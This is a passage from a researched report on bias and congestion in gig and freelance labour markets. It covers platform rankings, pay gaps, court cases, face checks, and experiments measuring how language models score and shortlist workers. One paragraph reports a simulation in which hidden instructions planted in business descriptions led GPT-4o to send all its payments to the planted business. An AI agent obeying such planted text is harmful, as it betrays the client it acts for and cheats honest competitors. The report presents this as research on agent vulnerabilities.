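The search results varied more. Across ten cities, TaskRabbit tended to rank Black men and white women below white men with similar records, but it ranked Black women higher. Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* gives average positions of 6.5 out of 15 for white men and 7.4 for Black men. The disadvantaged groups also differed from city to city. Hannák and colleagues think it unlikely that TaskRabbit intended these differences. They suggest its software may have learned from customers' ratings, reviews and clicks, as in the example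 of the movers. On Fiverr, they found no link between search position and race or gender.

An outside study of this kind can reveal a pattern across a whole platform that no single worker could notice, but it cannot establish the cause because outside researchers cannot inspect the ranking software. It also misses everyone who had already closed their account, including any workers who left because clients avoided them.

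Findings on women's ratings also conflict. Hannák and colleagues found no significant gender difference on TaskRabbit and slightly higher ratings for women on Fiverr. Zheng found in data from 12,799 Freelancer.com profiles that women were more likely than men to receive less than five stars. The platforms offer different kinds of work, and women who enter a field with few other women may be unusually good at it. On Fiverr, women's advantage was especially large in database work, where they made up 14% of workers.

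### Pay gaps without prejudiced clients

Uber's pay formula does not depend on gender, but Cook, Diamond and colleagues found in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021) that men earned about 7% more per hour than women among more than a million US drivers. One of the researchers worked for Uber, so the study had far more detailed data than an outsider could collect from public profiles.

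According to Cook and colleagues, three factors explain the whole gap:

| Factor | Share of the gap | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Men had more experience driving for Uber | one third | 2.3 percentage points |
| Men drove 2.2% faster | one half | 3.5 percentage points |
| Men drove in places with higher surge prices and shorter waits | the rest | 1.2 percentage points |

"The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy ..." attributes the gap in hourly earnings between male and female Uber drivers to differences in experience, driving speed and where they drove. It found no sign that discrimination by customers contributed. This is strong evidence about how Uber's pay formula turned driving into earnings, but it leaves open why men and women differed on those three factors. Safety, for instance, played some part in where people drove. If women avoid a profitable area at night because they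 feel unsafe there, they lose earnings even under a neutral pay formula.

Workers on freelance marketplaces usually set their own rates, so a pay gap can also arise from what they charge. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, inferred gender from names on Upwork and found that women have held about 63% of freelancer accounts since 2022. A gender pay gap persists there despite equal access to the marketplace.

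If a woman asks for $45 an hour and an equally good man asks for $50, she will earn 10% less even if clients hire them equally often. Asked rates seem to matter a great deal, since they had a correlation of 0.93 with paid rates on the platform that Deschamps and colleagues studied. Recruiters also treated a higher rate as a sign of competence, although on balance it made them less interested in hiring. A woman who asks for less may therefore win more jobs but look less skilled. If her AI assistant suggests a rate based on what she charged before, it will carry an old gap into every new contract. Basing the suggestion on the rates of all workers with similar skill would be fairer.

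Some of these differences begin before a worker joins a platform. *Platforms as inequality regimes* (2025), a study of freelance legal workers, concluded that platform work amplified disadvantages already present in the ordinary legal profession. Because the study is small and qualitative, it can help explain how this happens but can't establish how often.

### Rules that apply to everyone

Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, argues that most platforms assume the typical worker is a mobile, digitally engaged man without family responsibilities. Rules designed for that worker can burden everyone else, even if they don't mention any group.

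The best-known case to reach a court concerned Deliveroo's old booking system in Italy. According to Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, the software scored riders on reliability and participation, and those with the highest scores chose their work sessions first. Whatever the reason for their absence, riders who failed to cancel a session at least 24 hours ahead could lose points and, with them, access to later sessions.

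Three unions challenged the system, and the court ruled against Deliveroo on December 31, 2020. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court objected that the software treated legally protected reasons for missing work, such as illness or a strike, the same as any other. Although the rule was neutral, it penalized riders for using a right, since one who joined a strike would suffer the same loss as one who overslept.

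*Algorithmic Discrimination and Workers' Rights* (2022) classes the Deliveroo case as indirect discrimination against riders as a group, so the unions did not have to show that Deliveroo wanted to punish strikers. The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicize the decision and pay €50,000, according to *Italy*, a note from the International Organisation of Employers.

Deliveroo responded that it no longer used the system and that the trial had not produced any actual case of discrimination. The second point is partly fair, since even Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* describes the ruling as finding the booking system "potentially discriminatory". The case therefore does not show how many riders lost work. But a rule that treats riders who strike the same as riders who oversleep will penalize strikers if it works as designed. Unlike researchers who see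 only profiles and search results, a court can examine such a rule directly.

The same problem could return when assistants filter workers by response time. With Upwork's six-hour shortlists, a worker observing a religious holiday may miss out, just like one who ignored the invitation.

#### Face checks

Some gig platforms ask workers to take a selfie before or during work, and software compares it with the photo on file. The check is meant to stop people from sharing accounts. A worker who fails it can lose access to all jobs at once.

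Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, started working for Uber Eats in November 2019 and repeatedly had trouble with its facial recognition checks, according to EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The company removed him from the app in 2021 because of continued mismatches, and that October he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim* that Uber Eats tried to have the claim struck out, but the judge refused. The company settled for an undisclosed sum in 2024, and Manjang got his account back.

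Manjang and Uber Eats settled, so no tribunal decided whether the software had worked less well for him because he is Black. Uber Eats alleged that he had shared his account several times. According to Biometric Update, the company said that people were involved in its checks, while Manjang argued that nobody had checked his case.

Small differences in accuracy can have large effects because workers face these checks so often. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one group in 0.1% of checks and another in 1%, and each worker takes 200 checks a year. A worker in the first group then has an 18% chance of at least one wrong rejection during the year, compared with 87% for a worker in the second. The software's supplier could still truthfully advertise at least 99% accuracy for both groups. A wrongly rejected worker may lose two minutes or her income, depending on how fast a person can correct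 the error.

The software can fail for reasons other than race. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes US delivery workers who lost their accounts after they changed their appearance and the app failed to recognize them. Others in the same dispute lost theirs for reasons such as bad ratings for items the restaurant had forgotten to pack. The lawsuit ended in a $5.2 million settlement with Uber Eats, Fantuan and HungryPanda.

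### When workers turn clients away

Clients can face discrimination too. For *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2021), passengers in Boston took nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides on set routes, using names that sounded either white or African American. An earlier version, *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2016), reports that drivers canceled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. Among men in sparsely populated areas, drivers canceled on them more than three times as often.

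The effect on cancellations appeared on Uber, where drivers learned the passenger's name only after accepting the ride. The study found no such effect on Lyft, where drivers saw the name before accepting. Lyft drivers may still have discriminated, because they could ignore a request after seeing the name, and that would not count as a cancellation.

A randomized trial inside the Uber app, *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, supports the Boston result. Drivers who used the ordinary app were more likely to cancel when a passenger's name was more typical of African Americans.

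The cancellations did not make Uber passengers in Boston wait measurably longer. To find out why, Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024) simulated ride-hailing in Chicago in *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*. According to People of Color in Tech (2024), they estimated that at least 3% of drivers discriminate, but the software finds another driver so quickly that Black passengers lose little time. Waits were still unequal because many Black residents live in the south of the city, far from the center, where drivers gather.

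Fast rematching suits a taxi ride because one driver is about as good as another. It would help much less if a designer dropped a client a week before a deadline.

Discrimination also depends on the type of contact. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2025) posted more than 1,100 jobs on an Australian marketplace under invented male names, with some profiles making clear that the client was gay. Workers discriminated against the gay clients only when the task required being physically close to them, such as moving furniture inside the home. As a field experiment with real workers, the study is better evidence than a survey about attitudes. The result also fits the contrast between BlaBlaCar, where strangers share a car for hours, and the French freelance platform, where much of the work is remote.

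### Hiding names and photos

Clients who cannot tell a worker's race or gender cannot choose on that basis, so hiding names and photos should remove this cause of unequal outcomes, at least until the two sides meet. On Fiverr, where the work is remote, many workers were already hiding their faces when Hannák and colleagues collected their data. The table shows how many reviews these workers had.

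| Profile picture | Average number of reviews | Median |
|---|---|---|
| White worker | 104 | 6 |
| Asian worker | 101 | 8 |
| Black worker | 65 | 4 |
| Image that shows no person, such as an advertisement | 94 | 10 |
| No picture | 18 | 0 |

Workers whose profile picture showed something other than themselves did about as well as white workers, while those with no picture did worst. Some workers without a picture had probably never tried seriously to find work, so the missing picture may not explain their results. But clients may also distrust an empty profile. In an experiment on a mock marketplace, *Designing for justice in freelancing* (2024) found that anonymity put all freelancers at a disadvantage. Small labels signaling a worker's identity, and information about the makeup of the platform's community, encouraged people to hire women and non-white freelancers.

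In a simulated hiring study, Zhu and co-authors found bias against Black workers and in favor of Asian workers, women and attractive people. Information about each candidate reduced discrimination, but information about the candidate's subgroup could increase it. A platform that hides photos should therefore show clients something more useful instead, and work samples and a record of deadlines met would be safer than a statistic about workers from a particular country.

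Offering fewer candidates to choose from also reduced discrimination in that study. This is a reason to use shortlists, but only the people on them benefit. If an assistant picks three names from a biased ranking, those three may face less prejudice from the client, but the ranking has already excluded everyone else.

Hiding identity fails when the other side learns it soon afterwards and can still back out with little penalty. Uber hid passengers' names until the driver had accepted, and some drivers then canceled. A freelance platform that hides photos until a video interview would run the same risk. It could score a written work sample first and require clients to give a reason if they reject the top-scoring candidate after the call. Ge and colleagues warn that removing names could also lead to unequal treatment in other ways. For example, drivers who can't see a passenger's name could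 still discriminate by neighborhood.

Hiding a worker's photo does not correct their past ratings, because many of the clients who left them could see the photo. New workers would benefit most from hidden photos, since they have no biased record. But they also have the least other evidence to offer, so they would be hurt most if clients distrust anonymous profiles.

An assistant makes it easier to give a client the information she needs without details that might prejudice her. It could pass on prices, work samples and interview transcripts but withhold names, photos and video until she has ranked the candidates. Where the law allows, the platform should still keep data on race and gender, stored where the ranking software cannot use it, because otherwise the platform cannot check whether the ranking disadvantages anyone. Hiding names from the assistant itself is less certain to prevent bias,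 since a language model may infer a worker's background from a school, a club or a choice of words.

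## How language models judge workers

A language model that scores workers for a client has to weigh parts of each profile against one another. The client may ask for five years' experience at €400 a day, but she rarely says how much experience she would give up for a lower rate or a better reputation. The model applies its own weights to these factors, and they usually don't appear in its output. Researchers can estimate them by changing one detail of a profile at a time and comparing the scores.

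### The Malt experiment

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested how a language model scores freelancers for jobs. They did the study in 2025 at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they worked. They created 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers, who build both the visible part of a website and the software behind it, and paired each profile with each of 16 job briefs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Malt was also using on its platform, scored all 172,800 pairs.

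Every brief offered €400 a day for six months and required at least five years' experience. The briefs differed in the client's first name, firm size, hours and whether the developer could work remotely. The profiles differed in skills, experience, rate, education, past employers and reputation on the platform. The first name on each profile suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The researchers left out Arab women because they were so rare among Malt's developers.

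The prompt was to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10, with a short justification, and included no instructions about fairness. Scores averaged about 6.5. The table shows the largest effect of each departure from an ideal candidate.

| Difference from the ideal candidate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience | −2.25 |
| No projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.19 |
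| Skills far from those required | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.52 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 |
| Wants different hours | −0.09 |
| Bachelor's degree, not a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 |

The effects of hours and names were too small to distinguish from zero. One completed project with a five-star rating cut the penalty for missing reputation by about half, to 0.56.

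A simple sum of effects like these explained 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much like a fixed formula. It was also consistent when the researchers ran every pair three times, with the score varying for only 2.48% of pairs.

### Equal averages, unequal weights

Names had near-zero effects on average, but the model weighed other details differently for women and men. Women lost more points than men for charging too little and for lacking experience in the client's industry, and fewer for charging too much or having too little experience.

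An Arab man with an ideal profile scored 0.026 points below a European man with the same profile. The gap grew by 0.068 points when both men lacked a reputation. However, the model deducted 0.071 fewer points from Arab men than from European men for having too little experience. These differences roughly cancel out on average, but an experienced Arab developer who has just joined the platform still scores 0.094 points below an otherwise identical European newcomer.

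The average gap of 0.094 points is less than a tenth of the penalty both men receive for being new. But if the model scores in half points, that average could mean that about one such profile in five loses half a point while the others lose nothing. Losing half a point can easily decide who makes the shortlist when candidates are nearly equal.

The averages also varied by occupation. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the test on writers of web content meant to rank well in search engines, a field where most of Malt's freelancers are women. On average, women's names lowered scores and Arab men's names raised them slightly.

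Hoffmann and colleagues then had the model rank three developers at a time. Skills became by far the most important factor, and experience and reputation counted for much less. Names, education and the prestige of past employers counted for more, perhaps because small details break ties between similar candidates. The ranking results matter for assistants because choosing a shortlist means comparing workers. But the researchers call this analysis preliminary, and their appendix repeats the scoring prompt where the ranking prompt should be, so its exact wording is unclear.

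### How the model compares with clients and workers

In July 2026, Deschamps and colleagues reported experiments in which recruiters on a large European freelance platform rated realistic profiles. Two of the Malt researchers also worked on these experiments. Neither the recruiters nor the model showed a clear average preference between male and female developers, and neither gave much weight to a master's degree.

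A first completed job raised the model's score by about 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for recruiters' interest in hiring. Part of this gap arises because people's ratings are noisier, which makes any single detail look less important. The model and the recruiters are closer in how they weigh reputation against price. For recruiters, a first job made up for a rate roughly €150 a day higher, while for the model it more than made up for a rate €100 above the client's.

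The model and the recruiters clearly treated low rates differently. The model deducted 0.3 to 0.6 points for any departure from the client's rate, and one justification it gave was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience." Recruiters' interest varied little across the lower half of the price range, but it fell by 0.65 standard deviations when a rate was €300 further above their budget. Newcomers often need a discount to win their first job, so a model with these weights would penalize them both for having no reputation and for offering the discount.

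The comparison is less clear for experience. The briefs in the Malt test stated a minimum of five years, so the heavy penalty for having only one partly reflected the instructions. Recruiters responded modestly to years of experience, but their interest rose by 0.24 standard deviations when a profile described a second past job. A worker's assistant could use that finding when it drafts a profile.

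A score for how well a worker suits the client also doesn't measure whether the worker will want the job. Deschamps and colleagues asked 824 freelancers to rate job offers. Remote work raised the freelancers' interest by 0.27 standard deviations, and they would give up about €1,500 a month for it. Recruiters who tried to predict these preferences undervalued remote work by €300 to €400 a month. An assistant that undervalues remote work in the same way may invite people who are likely to refuse.

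### The advantage of the first proposal

Proposals usually reach a client one after another, and some models tend to accept the first without waiting for more. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' AI agents looked for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. Each customer's agent was instructed to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

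The agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that coming first gave a proposal a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, the leading models chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third-listed business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. Human clients favor the top of a page, so moving a marketplace from human readers to AI agents may shift the advantage from the highest-ranked worker to the fastest.

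A hasty choice can hurt the client too. When agents received 100 search results rather than three, customers' total gains in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably worsened its results.

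A restaurant's software can reply to a customer instantly, but a designer who is asleep can't reply to a client unless she has an assistant that drafts proposals for her. If clients' assistants favor early proposals, as the agents in this simulation did, having such an assistant could matter more than the quality of her work. A platform could avoid this by holding all proposals until a deadline and then passing them on together.

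The same simulation tested dishonest descriptions, including fake awards and hidden instructions telling agents to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o often sent all its payments to the business that had planted hidden instructions. On a labor marketplace, honest workers would lose jobs to those who manipulated the agent this way.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. The results show how severe the problem can be, but they are weak evidence of how severe it is in current assistants.

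### Models that prefer their own writing

A worker who writes her own profile may be at a disadvantage against one who lets a model write it, particularly if the client's assistant uses the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common and had each model they tested write a new summary for the top of every résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's summary of the same candidate.

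Xu and colleagues measured bias as the gap between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the alternative. After adjusting for signs of writing quality, the gap was 82% for GPT-4o, meaning it chose its own summary 91% of the time. The gap ranged from 67% to 82% across the larger models, which included GPT-4-turbo, LLaMA 3.3-70B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. Smaller models showed less bias. GPT-4o, LLaMA and DeepSeek preferred their own summaries even when human readers judged the person's to be better.

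Models favored their own text less strongly and less consistently when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's. For a worker, using a model at all therefore seems to matter more than guessing which one the client uses.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each simulation, five human-written résumés and AI-written versions of the same five competed for four interviews. A fair judge would pick two of each on average. The models were 23% to 60% more likely to pick the AI-written versions, giving them about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four interviews. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

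Upwork's Uma helps workers write proposals and also scores their interviews for clients. None of these experiments tested Uma, so it may not share this bias. If it does, workers who use its writing help would gain an advantage unrelated to the job.

### When clients follow a biased recommendation

A client who sees all the candidates can overrule a biased recommendation, but only if she doesn't simply accept it. Suppose an assistant recommends the man in 80% of cases where a man and a woman are equally good. A client who follows the recommendation half the time, and otherwise chooses between them at random, will hire the man in 65% of cases:

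$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

If she follows it nine times in ten, the figure rises to 77%.

Biased AI recommendations alter people's hiring decisions, according to *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), which looks at how recruiters use generative AI. But recruiters can add people whom the AI left out. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines the gender fairness of candidate lists made in three ways: by the AI alone, by recruiters searching on their own, and by recruiters who review the AI's recommendations and then add to them with a search.

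The recruiters in that study decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed to fill, so any gap between the lists may partly reflect differences between jobs. A client who receives three names in a chat window has less room to correct the AI, because she can reject any of them but can't restore a candidate she never saw.

### Many clients, one model

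A biased or mistaken judgment does more harm when many clients rely on it. Suppose ten clients are hiring for similar jobs, and each client's assistant has a 30% chance of passing a particular worker on to the client. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten turn her down is:

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

If all ten assistants use one model and reach the same verdict, the chance is 70%. The table adds two cases in between.

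| How the ten clients screen her | Chance that all ten turn her down |
|---|---|
| Ten independent screeners | 2.8% |
| Five models, two clients each | 17% |
| Two models, five clients each | 49% |
| One model | 70% |

In every row, an average of three clients consider the worker. With one model, though, either ten clients consider her or none do. Clients who check only their own assistant's decisions could not detect the difference.

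Verdicts vary more in real hiring because clients describe their jobs differently. But Gemini's scores in the Malt test were consistent, which suggests that very similar briefs would get very similar verdicts.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real applications. The study covered 3.4 million people who applied through pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen candidates for 156 employers. Its software used 555 models, none of them language models, for the 1,746 jobs in the study, so many jobs shared a model. The software rejected about 42% of applications on average.

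If those rejections had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% if rejections were independent. These rough estimates ignore differences between jobs, but the researchers accounted for those and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

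People the software kept rejecting may have applied more often, which would inflate these figures. To check, the researchers ran about 940 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But a person would need to apply for 25 related jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

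Language models from different companies can agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested ten open models from ten developers, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

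If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of applicants. It happened to 5.6% with the models' base versions, which were trained only to predict text, and to 17.3% with the finished versions, which had further training to follow instructions, called *post-training*.

Most of the increase occurred because the finished models paid more attention to qualifications, as clients would want, and so agreed more often about who was better qualified. Some of the people they shut out were weaker candidates. But the rate was higher for applicants over 40 (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%), although the groups had the same qualifications.

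### Biases that point in opposite directions

Bone and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which language models discriminated against women in hiring and others in which they favored women. The finished models they tested themselves mostly favored Black, female and younger applicants, but by widely varying amounts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 chose women 9.8 percentage points more often than men, and the penalty for older applicants ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points.

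These results need not contradict one another, because a single model's bias can vary by occupation. Gemini treated women's names neutrally among developers but penalized them among writers. Post-training can also reverse a bias. The base version of Granite 4 chose Black applicants 6.5 points less often than white applicants, while the post-trained version chose them 1.0 point more often. Model makers may be correcting well-known biases and sometimes overcorrecting.

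Age seems to have received less attention. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older applicants, and the average drop across all ten was 3.6 points. A model that favors women over equally qualified men still treats people differently because of sex. It should not count as a remedy for one that favors men, because the two biases affect different people in different jobs.

### What can reduce the errors

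Instructing the model is the easiest fix. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary. They also tried adding two small models with little preference for their own writing and taking a majority vote. The table shows how the gap changed.

| Model | No fix | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
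| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but it lets two weak models outvote a strong one. The experiment tested whether the panel was less biased, but not whether it still recognized good candidates, so a client should check that before using it.

More specific instructions have worked on newer models. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated hiring committees of AI agents with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Hiring rates were fairly even between groups, but the agents did not scrutinize candidates equally. They treated career gaps as suspicious, and details such as a university's standing or a candidate's hobbies affected how they judged ability.

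The researchers then told the agents to require job-relevant evidence before treating a gap as a risk or asking for further checks. Their overall measure of unfair burden fell by 72.3%, while the hiring rate changed by less than two percentage points. Part of that measure is based on wording that expresses suspicion in the agents' written assessments, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in wording. Even so, the approach suits freelance work, where gaps between projects are normal.

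**Hiding traits** removes the direct effect of a name, but the career gap and the university remain visible. The pymetrics games gave the software no information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from every model. Some of its models still recommended Black applicants at much lower rates than other applicants.

Randomizing the order of proposals stops speed from deciding who gets work, but each client's choice may still depend on the random order. A better method is to have the model compare the same workers several times in different orders and combine the results. Bone and colleagues used a version of this, placing each applicant first in half the trials. This method corrects for order but not for other biases.

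Changing how a model is trained could address the cause of its bias, but it may involve a trade-off. Bone and colleagues examined versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, saved at successive stages of its training. The bias against older applicants grew during the stage that trains the model on example answers. The model's ability to judge qualifications also improved most during that stage, so skipping it would make the model a worse recruiter. The researchers suggest that firms use their own training examples, which might also make different firms' models agree less often.

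Audits can catch what the other fixes miss if they check each job separately. US guidelines call for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

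Pooling jobs can hide even larger gaps. An assistant might recommend 60% of men and 40% of women for moving jobs, and the reverse for event staffing. If the same number of men and women applied for each type of job, and both types drew equally many applicants, each sex would have an overall rate of 50%. But each job on its own would fail, with a ratio of 0.67.

Given the Malt results, an auditor should also check whether reputation, price and experience count equally for every group. The audit should test the task the assistant performs, since a model that scores people evenly may not rank them evenly, and it should be repeated when the model changes. Shared exclusion is harder to audit because detecting it requires comparing many clients' verdicts on the same workers. A platform has those records for the screening it does itself. For assistants that clients bring, a regulator or researcher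 could send the same set of test profiles to each one and count how many workers they all turn down.

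## Who bears the cost when posting and applying become cheap

A client's assistant can write a job post in seconds, and a worker's assistant can answer it just as fast. Someone still has to work out whether the client means to hire and whether the worker can do the job. When writing took time, the post and the application gave some evidence of both. Now that writing takes almost no time, a tool that saves one person a few minutes can leave people on the other side of the market with hours of checking.

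### Congestion and signals of effort

When a freelance marketplace is congested, clients may receive more applications than they can read, and workers may see more job posts than they can usefully answer. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that clients on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Spending one minute on each would take an hour.

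A *signal of effort* is something people trust because it takes time or skill to produce. A detailed job post suggests that the client is serious, and a proposal tailored to the post suggests that the worker has read it and suits the job. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that such a signal works when the people it is meant to identify can produce it more easily than others can.

Suppose a tailored proposal takes 10 minutes for a designer who suits the job and 40 minutes for one who doesn't, and either would spend up to 20 minutes to improve their chances of being hired. Only the suitable designer will write one, so a tailored proposal is good evidence that a designer suits the job. If AI cuts the time to one minute for both, both will send one and the client can no longer tell them apart from their proposals.

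### Job posts written by AI

The best evidence on making job posts easier to write comes from a field experiment on a large online labor market, which Wiles and Horton (2025) report in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*. Between June 7 and July 20, 2023, the platform randomly divided 181,962 people who had started to post their first job into two groups. It offered one group a language model that would turn a sentence or two into a full post, which they could edit. The other group wrote their own posts.

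About 75% of clients accepted the offer, and most of them published the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The table's results come from an earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024).

| Outcome | No AI draft | Offered an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who published a post | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Minutes spent writing a post | 8.1 | 4.5 |
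| Applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Posts that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Clients who hired someone | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the 2025 version, posting rose by 19% and writing time fell by 44%. According to MIT Sloan, posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The increase in posting and the lower chance of a hire almost exactly cancel, since 1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01, and the number of matches did not rise.

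One reason is that easy drafting attracted people who were not serious about hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some only wanted to see who was available. Clients in the group with AI drafts also contacted fewer of their applicants, an average of 1.35 per post compared with 1.60 in the other group.

The other reason is that the posts became vaguer. A client who needs a programmer with four years' experience in two particular languages might publish a request for an experienced go-getter with a background in software. Wiles and Horton's model shows why this matters. If each of $N$ applicants has a probability $q$ of suiting the job, the chance that at least one does is:

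$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Suppose a post draws 16 applicants, and $q$ is 10% for a specific post, 5% for a vague one and 7% for an AI draft. The client then has an 81% chance of finding someone suitable with the specific post, 56% with the vague one and 69% with the draft. The draft improves the chances of a client who would otherwise have written a vague post, but lowers them for one who would have written a specific post and uses the draft to save time.

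AI drafts also made it harder for workers to judge how serious a client was. The median post grew from 56 words to 88, while very long posts became shorter. Clients without AI who spent more time on their posts wrote longer ones and attracted more applicants, but among AI-drafted posts, the ones that took the least time attracted more applicants.

Clients outside the main English-speaking countries received an average of 16.4 applications per post, up from 14.7, which roughly halved their gap with clients in English-speaking countries. But they were no more likely to hire, and the share of their offers that workers accepted fell from 69% to 63%.

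The drafts came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model. A current assistant can ask clients what they need before writing, which could make posts more specific. But better writing would not keep out clients who are only browsing.

### How workers lose more than clients save

Wiles and Horton estimate that workers' losses per post were about six times as large as clients' time savings. The figures in the 2024 draft show roughly how such a ratio can arise. For each group of clients, the net loss in time is:

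$$\text{net loss} = \text{extra applications}\times\text{time per application} - \text{clients' time saved}$$

For every 1,000 clients in each group, workers sent about 4,050 applications to those without AI drafts and 5,230 to those with them. Both groups made 48 hires, so the extra 1,180 applications led to no additional hires, and applications per hire rose from about 84 to 109.

About 248 of the 1,000 clients would have posted a job without AI. They saved 3.6 minutes each, or 15 hours in total. If we assume that an application takes five minutes, a figure that doesn't come from the experiment, workers spent an extra 98 hours, between six and seven times what the clients saved.

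The ratio of loss to saving depends on the relative value of clients' and workers' time. If a client's hour is worth three times a worker's, the loss falls to about twice the saving. Some of the extra applications may also have replaced applications to other jobs. In that case, workers wasted less time than calculated, but other clients lost applicants.

The time per application matters most. If each application took less than about 45 seconds, the extra applications would take workers less time than the clients saved. Workers' AI assistants can already draft proposals that quickly. But workers who can apply in seconds will probably apply for more jobs, and clients will have more proposals to read.

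### Help that raised hiring

Writing help for workers can still lead to more hires. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, studied nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labor market. Those who got help with their résumés were 8% more likely to find work, and the clients who hired them were no less satisfied.

This tool mostly corrected spelling and grammar. Wiles and colleagues suggest that clearer writing makes a worker's ability easier to see but isn't itself a sign of ability. Correcting a résumé's errors doesn't change the person or the jobs it describes, whereas an AI that drafts the résumé can supply the content too.

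The 2023 version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* raises the possibility that the gain for the whole market is smaller than 8%, because workers with and without help were competing for the same jobs. Some of the hires may have come at the expense of workers who got no help.

Recommendations to clients seem to have carried less of this risk. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) describes an experiment in which a platform suggested workers for clients to invite to apply. Technical jobs with recommendations were 20% more likely to fill, and the increase was largest for jobs likely to attract few applicants. Horton found no evidence that clients hired fewer of the workers the platform had not recommended.

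The recommendations saved clients a search, and few additional workers were asked to apply. Clients still wrote their own posts, so workers could judge how serious each client was. A shortlist from an AI assistant might work the same way if it adds suitable people to a small pool of applicants. When a job already has 60 applicants, a shortlist mainly affects which applications the client reads.

### When every cover letter fits the job

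On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com gave many of its workers the AI Bid Writer, a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job post with one click. Clients could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzes 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing on the site.

Using it raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the client, by 3.56 percentage points, about half the earlier average of 7%. The estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the effect faded after two months. The weakest writers' cover letters improved about twice as much as the best writers'.

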